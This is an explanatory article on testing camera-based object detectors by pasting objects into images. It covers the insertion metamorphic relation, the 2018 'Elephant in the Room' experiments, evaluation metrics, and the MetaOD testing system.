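# Testing camera-based object detectors by inserting objects into images

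## Object detectors and the test of adding an object

Object detectors are models that locate and identify the objects in an image. They are used in self-driving cars, surveillance systems, robots and medical imaging. Developers normally test a detector on photographs in which people have marked the objects by hand, but they can also look for errors without these marks. A tester runs the detector on a photograph, adds one object to an empty part of it, runs the detector again and compares the two outputs. Since the new object does not cover any others, the detector should still find everything it found the first time. If it no longer finds a cyclist, for example, it has made a mistake on at least one of the two images. Experiments in 2018 showed that pasting an object into an image can change detections elsewhere in it, and in 2019 a system named MetaOD used this effect to test detectors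 automatically.

### What a detector returns

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture. An object detector returns a list of detections, each with a bounding box (the rectangle around the object), a class label such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, which introduced MetaOD, Wang and Su (2019) write the output as N triples (b, l, c) of box, label and score, where N is the number of objects that the detector recognised. In most detectors the labels come from a fixed set. COCO, the field's main benchmark, is a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, and a detector with only those classes has no label for a wheelbarrow.

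The network inside a detector produces far more boxes than the user sees. The detector removes boxes whose confidence scores fall below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, it keeps a detection with a score of 0.51 and removes one with a score of 0.49. A lower threshold keeps more of the real objects but also more of the mistakes.

Many networks put several boxes around the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating the process with the highest-scoring box left. If three boxes around one car have scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.60, NMS keeps only the one with 0.91. NMS can also delete a correct box when two real cars are close together in the picture, and *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026)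 lists unstable results in dense scenes as one of the drawbacks of NMS.

A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that probably contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD predict boxes and classes directly across the whole image; early versions of YOLO divide the image into a grid and predict a fixed number of boxes in each cell. For years two-stage detectors were more accurate but slower. Transformer detectors, starting with DETR, output a fixed number of predictions. Their training matches each real object to exactly one prediction, so they need no NMS. These families have since become more alike. The one-stage detector in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) returns at most 300 detections by default, without NMS. It also has an optional output of 8,400 candidate boxes, which needs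 NMS and is usually slightly more accurate. The same trained model can therefore give two different lists of detections for one photograph, so a tester comparing lists has to keep every setting fixed.

### How researchers score a detector

A detector's box almost never matches the one a person drew exactly, so any comparison needs a tolerance. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. With an offset of 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 5,000 / 15,000, or 0.33. Under the common cut-off of 0.5, the boxes count as the same object at the 20-pixel offset but not at the 50-pixel one.

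Suppose people have marked five cars in a set of photographs, and a detector returns four car detections, three of which match a marked car. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, here 3/4. Recall is the share of marked objects that the detector found, here 3/5. Both change with the confidence threshold, sometimes sharply. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) compared the output of several detectors with human labels and combined precision and recall into the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For the detector Grounding DINO, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the F1 score on one dataset from 0.759 to 0.034.

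Average precision (AP) avoids this dependence on a single threshold. If the four car detections are sorted by score and the third is the wrong one, precision is 1 at recalls of 0.2 and 0.4, falls to 2/3 with the wrong detection, and rises to 3/4 at a recall of 0.6 with the last correct one. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, with the dip smoothed out. The two cars the detector missed add nothing to this area, so AP is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55, or 55 on a scale of 0 to 100.

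Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. The COCO version also averages over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tight boxes, and papers often call it AP. On COCO, the five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5, and the four models in *GTR* (2026) score between 53.6 and 59.4. The transformer detector in *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) was the first real-time detector to pass 60. Small gaps between these scores call for some caution. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) notes that AP depends on details such as how boxes are matched and how the curve is smoothed, so two programs can compute different values under the same name. The threshold also affects AP. Robinson and colleagues used 0.01 in their benchmark runs, which is probably far lower than anyone would choose for a working product.

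### The cost of labels and the oracle problem

All of these scores need labels, which are slow to make because a person has to draw a box around every object and name it. Griffin and colleagues assume 7 seconds per box. At that rate, labeling the 849,945 objects in COCO's training images takes 1,653 hours, and a cheap commercial service would charge about $30,600. For BDD, a collection of driving scenes, the figures are 2,502 hours and about $46,300. Careful work takes longer. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) used 34.5 seconds as its reference time for drawing and checking one good box, which would bring COCO to roughly 8,100 hours.

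Even then the labels are not definitive, since people disagree about objects that are blurred or half hidden. In *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling*, Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026) report that an earlier project took about 2,005 hours to collect at least 11 judgements on each object in COCO's 5,000 validation images, or 24 minutes an image. They add that in practice annotated datasets do not cover all the objects in their images.

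Another model could do the labelling at little cost. Griffin and colleagues labelled COCO's whole training set in under half an hour for 42 cents, but their best F1 score against human labels was 0.64 on COCO and 0.50 on BDD. That may be good enough for training, where a good number of labels can be wrong as long as most are right. Klees and colleagues trained a detector on mostly machine-made labels, at 1% of the usual labelling cost, and it scored 40.5, compared with 40.9 for one trained on human labels. In a test, however, labels are used to judge whether a particular detection in a particular photograph is correct, so a wrong label makes that judgement wrong.

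Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Labels can serve as the oracle for a labelled photograph, but nearly all photographs, including the street scenes a car's camera records, have none. Barr and colleagues note that without an automatic oracle, a human has to check each output, and the expense limits how much anyone can test.

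### Metamorphic relations

A tester can find some errors in a program without knowing the correct output for any input. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) explains the method using the identity sin(x) = sin(π − x). To test a program that computes the sine of an angle, the tester runs it on x and on π − x, then compares the results. If the program returns 0.84 for an angle of 1 and 0.79 for an angle of π − 1, it contains an error.

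A rule of this kind, which links a program's outputs on two or more related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed testing programs with such relations in *Metamorphic Testing*, and one of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If the program reports that the shortest route from c to a has length 34, the answer is hard to check directly in a large network, but a tester can easily ask for the shortest route from a to c, which must have the same length if the network has no one-way links. They planted a mistake in the line of code that updates the distances and showed how follow-up queries like this could reveal it.

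The sine program also shows the method's limits. The values 0.84 and 0.79 cannot both be right, but comparing them does not show which is wrong, or whether both are. *PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the whole group of related runs as the unit of testing, whereas conventional testing judges each run by itself. Agreement between runs proves even less than disagreement, because a program that returned 0 for every angle would satisfy the relation.

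The relation also has to be true. For the sine function, it is a theorem. In other fields, people guess their relations, mine them from data or crowd-source them. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls this the method's "perennial weakness", because a test based on a doubtful relation gives doubtful results. A rule about photographs has no mathematical proof, so the case for it has to come from what it means to detect objects.

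### The insertion relation

Under the insertion relation, the rule for photographs, adding an object that does not overlap any other must leave the detections of all other objects unchanged. A detector should report what is visible, and a cyclist who was visible before is still visible after a car is added to an empty stretch of road. Wang and Su forbid overlap because a detector could reasonably miss a cyclist covered by the pasted car. They also exclude the new object from the comparison, because a pasted car can look odd against its background and failing to recognise it is not necessarily an error.

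In a 2026 paper on robots, *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues give a related rule as an example. If a program finds lesions in a medical image, it should still find them after someone attaches an independent region to the image. This rule catches only lost detections. The insertion relation is stricter because it also forbids new detections other than that of the inserted object.

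In a made-up example, a street image contains three cars and a cyclist, and the detector finds all four objects at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The tester then pastes a fourth car onto an empty piece of road, well clear of everything else, and runs the detector on the edited image at the same threshold.

| Object in the scene | Detection in original image | Detection in edited image |
|---|---|---|
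| Parked car | car, 0.94 | car, 0.93 |
| Oncoming car | car, 0.88 | car, 0.89 |
| Distant car | car, 0.67 | car, 0.65 |
| Cyclist | cyclist, 0.58 | none |
| Pasted car | not in the image | car, 0.90 |

To compare the lists, the tester sets aside the detection of the pasted car and pairs the remaining boxes across the lists when they have the same class and a high enough IoU. The three original cars all have matches, and small changes in their scores do not matter. The cyclist has no match, so this is a missed detection and the pair of images violates the insertion relation. An extra "pedestrian" beside a lamp post in the edited image's output would be a spurious detection, which is also a violation. Real detectors also lose objects this way. Wang and Su show a traffic scene in which a bike rider and several cars disappear from the output after one more vehicle is inserted.

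If both lists were correct, they would differ only in the pasted car, because nothing else in the street has changed. They also differ on the cyclist, so at least one list is wrong. The obvious explanation is that the detector missed a real cyclist in the edited image, but it may instead have mistaken a figure on a poster for a cyclist in the original. The automatic comparison doesn't show which of these happened, though a person can usually tell quickly by looking at the photograph.

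Sometimes nobody can tell which of the detector's answers is wrong. Klees and colleagues show a seat in a train that human annotators split evenly between "bench" and "couch". A detector that drops such an object after an insertion has been inconsistent, but it is hard to call either answer an error. The number of violations also depends on the detector's threshold. If the cyclist's score in the edited image was 0.47, a threshold of 0.4 would have kept the cyclist in the list, and the test would have recorded no violation.

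The test misses any mistake that the detector makes in both images. If the street also contained a pedestrian in deep shadow, and the detector missed her before and after the car was added, neither list would include her and the detector would pass. The same goes for a van that the detector labels "bus" both times. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. The insertion relation is complete as long as the new object hides nothing, but it is far from sound, because a detector that returned an empty list for every photograph would never violate it, even though its recall would be zero. A low rate of violations is therefore reassuring only if the detector finds most of the objects, and checking that still requires labels.

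## 2018: pasted objects change detections elsewhere in the image

### An elephant in a living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, showed that a detector can easily violate the insertion relation, although they did not use that name. They began with a COCO photograph of a man in a living room, sitting on the edge of a shabby chair and playing a video game, as described in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*. A Faster R-CNN detector found the man, the chair, a couch, a television, a cup and some books. They then cut an elephant out of another COCO photograph, pasted it into the living room at a series of positions, and reran the detector at each one.

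The detector found the elephant at some positions, missed it at many, and labeled it "chair" at one. These errors do not violate the insertion relation, because it compares only the detections of other objects. A change in those detections violates the relation if the elephant covered nothing. The detector missed the books at several elephant positions and the cup at two, and at one position it labeled the chair a couch. According to Quanta Magazine, such errors occurred even when the elephant was far from the affected objects.

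### Random pairs and duplicated objects

Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that an elephant in a living room is a contrived example, so they also made edited images at random. They picked pairs of photographs from COCO's 2017 validation set and pasted a random object from one photograph into the other. They copied only the pixels inside the object's marked outline, with no blending at the edges. They moved the object across the photograph in steps of 10 pixels, keeping it fully inside the frame, which gave about a thousand edited images per pair. They left out objects too large to move much and objects too small to recognise without their surroundings.

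They ran five detectors on these images, all trained on COCO and free to download. Two were versions of Faster R-CNN, with mAP scores of 43 and 37. Two others, with scores of 36 and 33, were versions of Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN by also outlining each object. The fifth was a small, fast SSD detector with a score of 21. The highest-scoring detector, also used in the living-room example, was probably among the best available at the time. It took 1.83 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card, about three times as long as the detector with the second-highest score.

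In one photograph, the strongest detector found two hot dogs and a table. After the researchers pasted in a keyboard, it found the keyboard with high confidence but labelled one hot dog, which the keyboard partly covered, as both a sandwich and a doughnut. It also labelled the visible part of a small sign as a book. With the keyboard at other positions, it labelled the area under the table as a couch and the hot dog on the left as a teddy bear. In another photograph, a pasted bear caused the same detector to report a kite, a knife and a mobile phone, depending on where the bear was.

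These examples show how strange the errors can be, but they give little evidence of how common the errors are. Rosenfeld and colleagues ranked the edited images by the number of classes that appeared in the output for the edited image but not for the original, and printed a handful from the top. In several of them, the pasted object also covers part of something else, so a changed label there may be reasonable.

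COCO has few photographs of keyboards among hot dogs, and a model arguably shouldn't be expected to handle combinations absent from its training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that no training set can be expected to include every pair of classes, and COCO's 80 classes give 3,160 pairs. People also recognise objects out of context, though more slowly. To remove the unfamiliar combinations, the researchers copied an object and pasted it elsewhere *in the same photograph*. New detections still appeared. The detector labelled the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television, and the bottom of a partly covered plant a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby. The experiment used only four photographs and one detector, and a second cow beside a television is still an unusual scene, but the results suggest that the effect does not require a new pairing of classes.

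The researchers also uploaded a couple of edited images to Google's public image-analysis service, which detects objects and reads text. The service read a sign as "dog bi" with the keyboard in one position and as "La Cop" with the keyboard in another. The keyboard was far from the sign both times.

### The matching score

To measure how often other detections changed, Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a number for how well two lists of detections agree. They pair boxes of the same class across the two lists so that the total overlap of the pairs is as large as possible, and then compute

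S = (sum of the overlaps of the matched boxes) / max(detections in the edited image − 1, detections in the original image)

The 1 removes the detection of the inserted object, which has no counterpart in the original image. S is 1 if every box has a perfect match, and it falls when boxes move, disappear or appear.

Suppose a detector finds four objects in the original image. In the edited image, it finds three of them again, each with an overlap of 0.9, and also detects the inserted object. The edited image then has four detections, so the denominator is max(4 − 1, 4) = 4, and S = 2.7/4 = 0.675.

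The formula goes wrong when the detector misses the inserted object. Suppose it finds all four original objects again with perfect overlap, misses the elephant, and reports a chair where there is none. The edited image has five detections, the denominator is max(5 − 1, 4) = 4, and S = 4/4 = 1. The formula subtracts one detection for the elephant, but here that cancels out the false chair, so S shows no change. If the detector had also found the elephant, the chair would have lowered S to 4/5 = 0.8. Since missed elephants were a main finding of the paper, this situation was probably not rare. A tester can avoid the problem by checking for a detection where the object was pasted and removing it from the list only if it exists.

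S is also an average over the whole scene, so a single missed detection lowers it less in a crowded photograph. If a detector loses one object out of ten and matches the other nine perfectly, S is still 0.9, even though the loss violates the insertion relation.

### How often other detections changed

Rosenfeld and colleagues computed their statistics on 29 photographs, moving the pasted object in steps of 5 pixels. The table gives the percentage of positions where the other detections changed, for five match thresholds. A higher threshold makes the comparison stricter.

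| Positions counted | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All positions, ignoring changes of class | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Inserted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Inserted object covers no original box | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object changed other detections at 20.6% of positions. The figure was still 15.9% when changes of label alone, such as couch to chair, were not counted. But at many of these positions the pasted object covered something, which could explain the change.

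The last row matters most because it includes only positions where the pasted object's bounding box touches none of the boxes from the original image, so overlapping boxes can't explain the changes. Its figures are the only ones in the table that bear on the insertion relation. The condition is strict, because two bounding boxes can overlap at the corners while the objects inside them do not. Even so, the other detections changed at 4.5% of positions. A tester can try many positions in each photograph and needs only one where the detector fails. MetaOD took advantage of this a year later.

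At a threshold of 0.99, the figures rise to 75.6% for all positions and 22.4% for those without overlap. Most of this increase is probably harmless. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels moves sideways by one pixel, its IoU with the old box is 9,900/10,100, or 0.98, which is below the threshold. But the 22.4% shows that a pasted object often slightly affects boxes it does not touch.

The percentages are ambiguous because Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the threshold in two ways. In their text, a position counts as affected if S falls below the threshold, but in the caption to their results, the threshold is the smallest overlap at which two boxes match. At a threshold of 0.5, the earlier example, with one of four objects lost and S at 0.675, would count as unaffected by the first definition and affected by the second. Under the first definition, the 4.5% figure leaves out many positions where the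 detector lost an object. Under the second, it covers changes to the original objects but not spurious detections. Either way, it probably understates how often the insertion relation failed on these photographs.

The sample is also small. Neighbouring positions are 5 pixels apart, so a failure at one is likely to recur at the next, and a few sensitive photographs could account for much of the 4.5%. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not state which detector produced the figures or how much they varied between photographs. The experiment shows that the effect exists without overlap, but a different set of photographs could easily give a rate two or three times higher or lower.

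### Chain reactions in non-maximum suppression

Rosenfeld and colleagues list several possible causes but investigate only one, briefly, so most of the evidence on causes comes from later work by other groups. Two of their suggestions cannot explain changes in the detection of an object far from the pasted one. The first is partial covering, which the last row of the table rules out. The second is that the pooling steps inside a network make its output sensitive to small shifts of an object. This could explain why the elephant was detected in some positions and not others, but not why the detection of the cup changed, because the cup did not move.

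NMS could let a change to one object affect the detection of another. Suppose a detector puts three boxes of 100 by 100 pixels around a row of tightly parked cars, each box 35 pixels to the right of the last, with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.48, and the two outer boxes have an IoU of 0.18. If NMS deletes any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring box that it has kept is above 0.45, it deletes the second box, and the detector reports only the first and third cars.

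Now a tester pastes a dustbin over the left edge of the first car, and that car's score drops to 0.40, below a confidence threshold of 0.5. Nothing now deletes the second box, so it deletes the third car's box, although the dustbin is 50 pixels away from that box. The second box does not count as a match for the third, because their IoU is 0.48, below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

In this example the dustbin covers part of the first car, and NMS only passes the effect on to other boxes. If the dustbin didn't overlap any car, something else would first have to change a score, because NMS cannot start the chain. That change can be tiny. If the first two boxes had scores of 0.81 and 0.80, a drop of 0.02 in the first would let the second delete both of the others. The chain also needs a continuous line of overlapping boxes of the same class, so it can run along a row of parked cars or through a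 crowd, but not across an empty floor from an elephant to a cup.

If NMS were the main cause, transformer detectors without NMS should be mostly unaffected. No one seems to have repeated the elephant experiment on them at scale, but they do react strongly to an object's surroundings. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) took COCO photographs with a single object and replaced the background with a different real scene that contained no detectable objects. The number of missed objects rose by 90% for Deformable DETR, 152% for D-FINE and 184% for RF-DETR, none of which needs NMS. It rose by 227% for Faster R-CNN, which uses NMS, but each photograph had only one object, so there were no neighbouring objects for a chain reaction to spread through.

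Transformer detectors have a learned substitute for NMS that can in principle act over any distance. They use a fixed set of internal vectors, called queries, each of which becomes one prediction. In a step called self-attention, each query takes in information from the others, even if their boxes don't overlap. *DS-Det* (2025) describes how this lowers the scores of redundant boxes. In *MDS-DETR*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) designed a version in which each query attends only to queries with higher scores. They noticed that if the best query for an object had no duplicates among these, it might attend to unrelated queries instead, which could distort its prediction. To prevent this, they added an extra element for such queries to attend to. By the same logic, a pasted elephant with a high score could disturb the query for a cup across the room, but neither paper tested this with inserted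 objects.

### Features from outside the box

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that most of what they saw had one cause, which they called feature interference. A detector's network converts an image into a coarse grid of features, and each cell of the grid depends on a patch of the image much larger than the cell itself. To classify a cup, a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN pools the features in a rectangle around it. Some of these features reflect pixels in the rectangle that are not part of the cup, and some reflect pixels outside the rectangle. An elephant pasted next to the cup can therefore change the features used to compute the cup's score. If the score was just above the confidence threshold, a small drop is enough to remove the cup from the output.

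Their evidence is a photograph of a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 labelled as a zebra. When they blacked out everything outside the cat's bounding box, the label was still "zebra". When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, it became "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to "dog".

The "zebra" label came from pixels inside the box but next to the cat, so a pasted object could have the same effect only if it overlapped the box. Only the final step is relevant to objects that don't overlap the box, because there the pixels outside the box changed the label by themselves. But this evidence comes from a single photograph, and a field of random noise is a far more drastic edit than one pasted object.

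Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, tested tens of thousands of detections for the same dependence. In some edits of each photograph, they kept the object and replaced everything around it with other backgrounds or plain grey. In others, they painted over the object and kept the surroundings. A detection based on the object itself should remain after the first kind of edit and disappear after the second. They combined the results into a score from 0 to 1.

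On COCO, the share of correctly located detections that scored 0.5 or lower was 27% for Faster R-CNN, 21% for SSD, and 15% or 29% for YOLOv3, depending on which network it was built on. Many detections therefore depended heavily on pixels away from the object. These edits replaced the entire surroundings at once, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often a single pasted object will change a detection.

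This cause can clearly act without overlap, and the remaining two causes depend on it. An unusual neighbour or an unnatural edge can affect the detection of a cup only if information about it reaches the features or the query that the detector uses to compute the cup's score. This can happen in most modern networks. Tsotsos told Quanta Magazine that by the last layers "you have everything connected to everything".

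### Learned context

Features from an object's surroundings often carry useful information, which the detector learns to use during training, though they could disturb a detection even if they carried none. For example, cups tend to stand on tables, and keyboards tend to lie near monitors. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding*, trained a network to guess an object's class from its surroundings alone, with the object masked out, and the guesses were good enough to choose sensible places for pasting new objects. A detector that has learned such regularities may lower a cup's score when the rest of the scene no longer looks like a place for cups. It may also detect objects that are not there. In one of Rosenfeld and colleagues' edited images, the detector reported a person near a pasted keyboard.

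Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed objects from images instead of inserting them, and filled the holes with plausible background. Rather than detectors, they tested classifiers, which decide which classes are present in a photograph, and segmentation models, which label every pixel. For the average class, in 34% of the photographs, removing some *other* object lowered the classifier's score for the class more than removing the object itself did. For example, the classifier often failed to recognise a keyboard without a monitor nearby. In real street photographs, a segmentation model labelled sidewalks with an IoU of 0.67 when there were cars in the scene and 0.40 when there were none. Removing the car from a photograph while leaving the rest of the street unchanged also produced such errors, so other differences between streets with and without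 cars may not fully explain the gap.

Newer detectors still have this problem. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated photorealistic scenes with one main object and up to five companions. The companions were either typical, meaning they often appear with the main object in COCO photographs (a microwave with a toaster), or unusual, meaning they rarely or never do (a giraffe with a toaster). As the number of companions rose from zero to four, the AP of Co-DINO, a transformer detector, fell from 90.8 to 85.5 with typical companions and twice as much, from 87.9 to 77.3, with unusual ones. People's accuracy hardly changed. They named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it stood alone and in 97.3% of those with companions it never appears with in COCO. For an image classifier on the same scenes, the rate fell from 98% to 67%.

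This is close to the elephant experiment, but Gairola and colleagues generated each scene from scratch, so they did not compare one scene before and after an insertion. Their AP also covers every object in the scene, including the unusual companions, so the detector may be missing the companions themselves. On real COCO photographs, Co-DINO scored 9.5 points lower when objects had unusual neighbours, and Grounding DINO, a transformer detector that takes its class names as text, scored 6.3 points lower. Training Co-DINO on images with unusual objects pasted in reduced its average gap on the generated scenes from 6.3 points to 1.0, as one would expect if it had learned the gap from its training data. On real photographs, though, the gap only fell from 9.2 to 8.8. Some of that gap may exist because photographs with odd combinations are harder for other reasons, such as smaller or half-hidden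 objects.

Learned context only partly explains Zlotnikov and colleagues' results. They ranked their replacement backgrounds by how often each kind of scene goes with each kind of object, and looked for any box in roughly the right place, whatever its score. In the worst-fitting fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%, whereas the average score of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. The detectors therefore often produced no usable box for an out-of-place object, rather than just a less confident one. But they did best in the middle fifth, where the share of objects with a box fell by 3.6%, compared with 9.9% in the best-fitting fifth. If they simply relied on familiar surroundings, they should have done best in the best-fitting fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a highly familiar scene creates specific expectations about lighting, size and position,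 which a pasted object then fails to meet.

Studies that paste objects into *training* images give mixed evidence. Dvornik and colleagues (2018) found that pasting objects at random positions did not improve a detector on PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller benchmark than COCO, while pasting them where the context network predicted them did. They thought random placement probably teaches a detector to ignore context it needs. In *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) pasted objects at random on COCO, sometimes putting giraffes next to soccer players, and improved seven models by an average of 1.3 points. They used more data, trained for longer and varied image size much more, any of which could explain the disagreement. Their result shows that a detector can be trained on many misplaced objects without losing accuracy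 on ordinary photographs, but not that detectors trained in the usual way ignore context.

Some designers want their detectors to use more context. In *Don't let the information slip away*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a transformer detector that deliberately draws on the background, because they argue that this improves accuracy. Showing that a detector relies on context therefore doesn't settle whether that reliance is a fault.

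### Unnatural edges

Rosenfeld and colleagues copied the elephant's pixels without blending, which left an abrupt edge of a kind that cameras rarely produce. They suggest that the detector's training data may not have contained such edges. If so, the crude editing could have caused some of the changes in detections, and a real elephant in the room would have caused fewer.

Detectors can pick up on such edges. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) pasted pictures of particular grocery products into indoor scenes, trained Faster R-CNN on the results, and tested it on real photographs of kitchens. Its mAP was 65.9 when they pasted the products without blending, and 73.7 when they made several copies of each scene that differed only in how the edges were blended. The variety made edges useless as a clue, so the detector had to learn what the products looked like. Smoother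 edges do not explain the gain, since one sophisticated blending method used alone gave only 58.4.

That detector had learned that a cut-out edge means an object. The detectors in the elephant experiment were trained on ordinary photographs, which don't teach this, so the edges were just unfamiliar to them. Later training studies also found that blending matters less than Dwibedi and colleagues' results suggest. Ghiasi and colleagues got similar results with and without blending, and none of the blending methods that Dvornik and colleagues tried made random pasting useful. Dwibedi and colleagues also argued that detectors rely more on local detail than on an object's place in the scene, which counts against learned context as an explanation. But they were detecting specific products, such as one brand of rice, and Dvornik and colleagues think context matters less for that task than for recognising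 a whole class of objects.

The unnatural edge around a pasted elephant can affect the detection of a cup that the elephant doesn't overlap, provided the edge is within the image area used to compute the cup's features. Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiment with duplicated objects is compatible with this explanation, because copying a cow within its own photograph creates a cut-out edge without adding an unfamiliar class.

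Two results from Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that pasted edges explain only part of the effect. When they changed how they blended objects into new backgrounds, the pattern of missed objects stayed the same. They also sorted the objects in unedited COCO photographs, which contain no pasted edges, by how well each one fitted its scene. Detectors missed between 29% and 66% more objects in the worst-fitting fifth than in the middle fifth. However, both results concern objects in unusual settings, not the neighbours of a newly inserted object. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test whether edges explain the elephant's effect on the cup. That would require pasting the elephant at the same position with several kinds of blending and checking each time whether the cup was still in the output.

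## 2019–2020: MetaOD turns the observation into an automatic test

Rosenfeld and colleagues slid objects across photographs in small steps and studied the changes afterwards. To turn this into an automatic test, a program must choose an object for any photograph, find a place for it and decide whether the detector has made a mistake, all without a person looking. Shuai Wang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich built MetaOD to do this and presented it at a software engineering conference in September 2020. MetaOD found tens of thousands of errors in eight detectors, four of them commercial services.

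### The relation as a formula

Let D(x) be the list of detections that a detector returns for an original image x, and let x′ be the edited image, which is x with one object inserted. In slightly simplified notation, Wang and Su's relation is

D(x) ≃ D(x′) \ {d}

where d is the detection of the inserted object, the backslash means "without", and ≃ means that the two lists are equal apart from small differences. In the earlier street example, the left side has four detections and the right side only three, because the cyclist is missing, so the relation fails.

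Removing d stops a badly pasted object from counting against the detector, but the test then never checks whether the detector finds the inserted object. A detector that missed the elephant at every position would still pass if it kept finding the cup and the books.

*MultiTest* (2024) makes the opposite choice. It describes a system that inserts 3D models of cars into street scenes recorded by both a camera and a laser scanner, and its relation adds the new car to the expected output instead of removing it from the actual one:

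D(x) ∪ {g} ≃ D(x′)

Here g is the inserted car's true box, which the program knows because it put the car there. The detector now has to find the new car as well as the old ones. This test is fair only if the new car looks real, so the system renders each car with the settings of the camera that took the original image, places it on the road surface and adjusts its colours to the scene. A flat cut-out from another photograph is less certain to look real, so it is safer to exclude it from the comparison, as Wang and Su do. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which concerns vehicles that share their sensor data, uses the same form of the relation and adds one for deletion, which requires the detector to find all the remaining objects after the program deletes one.

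Wang and Su also forbid overlap, since even a perfect detector cannot find a cyclist hidden behind a pasted car. *MultiTest*, by contrast, lets the new car cover others and excludes an existing car from the comparison only when more than 90% of it is hidden. A car that is 85% hidden still counts, although many people would miss it too. MetaOD's ban on overlap avoids disputes over such cases.

To enforce the ban, a program needs the positions of the existing objects. Without labels, it can only get these from the detector under test or from another model, so it may cover an object that the model missed. This is usually harmless, because an object absent from D(x) cannot go missing from D(x′).

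### When the inserted object has no detection, or two

The formula works smoothly only if the detector reports the inserted object exactly once. If the detector misses the object, the program must not remove any detections, or it will repeat the mistake in Rosenfeld and colleagues' matching score.

The program also has to identify which detection belongs to the inserted object. Suppose the detector labels a pasted van "truck". If the program matches by both position and label, it finds no "van" there, and the "truck" stays in the list as a spurious detection. If it matches by position alone, it removes the "truck", and the wrong label doesn't affect the test result. Matching by position alone fits Wang and Su's reasons for the exclusion better, since the mistake concerns only the pasted object.

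Double detections are harder to handle. NMS normally works on one class at a time, so a detector can report the same pasted van as both a "car" and a "truck", and removing one box leaves the other. This is a real mistake, but it is again about the inserted object, so a consistent program would ignore every box that lies mostly on the pasted pixels.

When the detector puts one box around two objects, the test result can depend on the order in which the program matches and removes boxes. Suppose an existing car 100 pixels wide stands directly beside a pasted car 80 pixels wide and equally tall, and the detector puts a single box around both. The box is 180 pixels wide, so its IoU is 100/180, or 0.56, with the existing car and 80/180, or 0.44, with the pasted one. If the program first matches the existing objects, it finds the existing car and reports no error. If it first removes the box that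 overlaps the pasted car most, it removes this box and then reports the existing car as missed. Such cases are probably uncommon with random placement, but MetaOD deliberately puts new objects near existing ones, where a detector is more likely to merge them.

The relation has fewer of these problems when the expected output includes g. Failing to detect the inserted car is then an error, and a second detection of it is a false positive.

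### The equality check

A detector's boxes usually shift a little between two images, so a test that required identical lists would report a violation almost every time. Both of the later papers reject exact equality for this reason. Wang and Su use mAP instead. They treat the detections in the original image as the ground truth and the remaining detections in the edited image as the predictions, and count an error if mAP is below 100%.

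Using the original output this way is only a convention, because either output may be wrong. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) notes the same possibility in a similar test of programs that locate people's joints.

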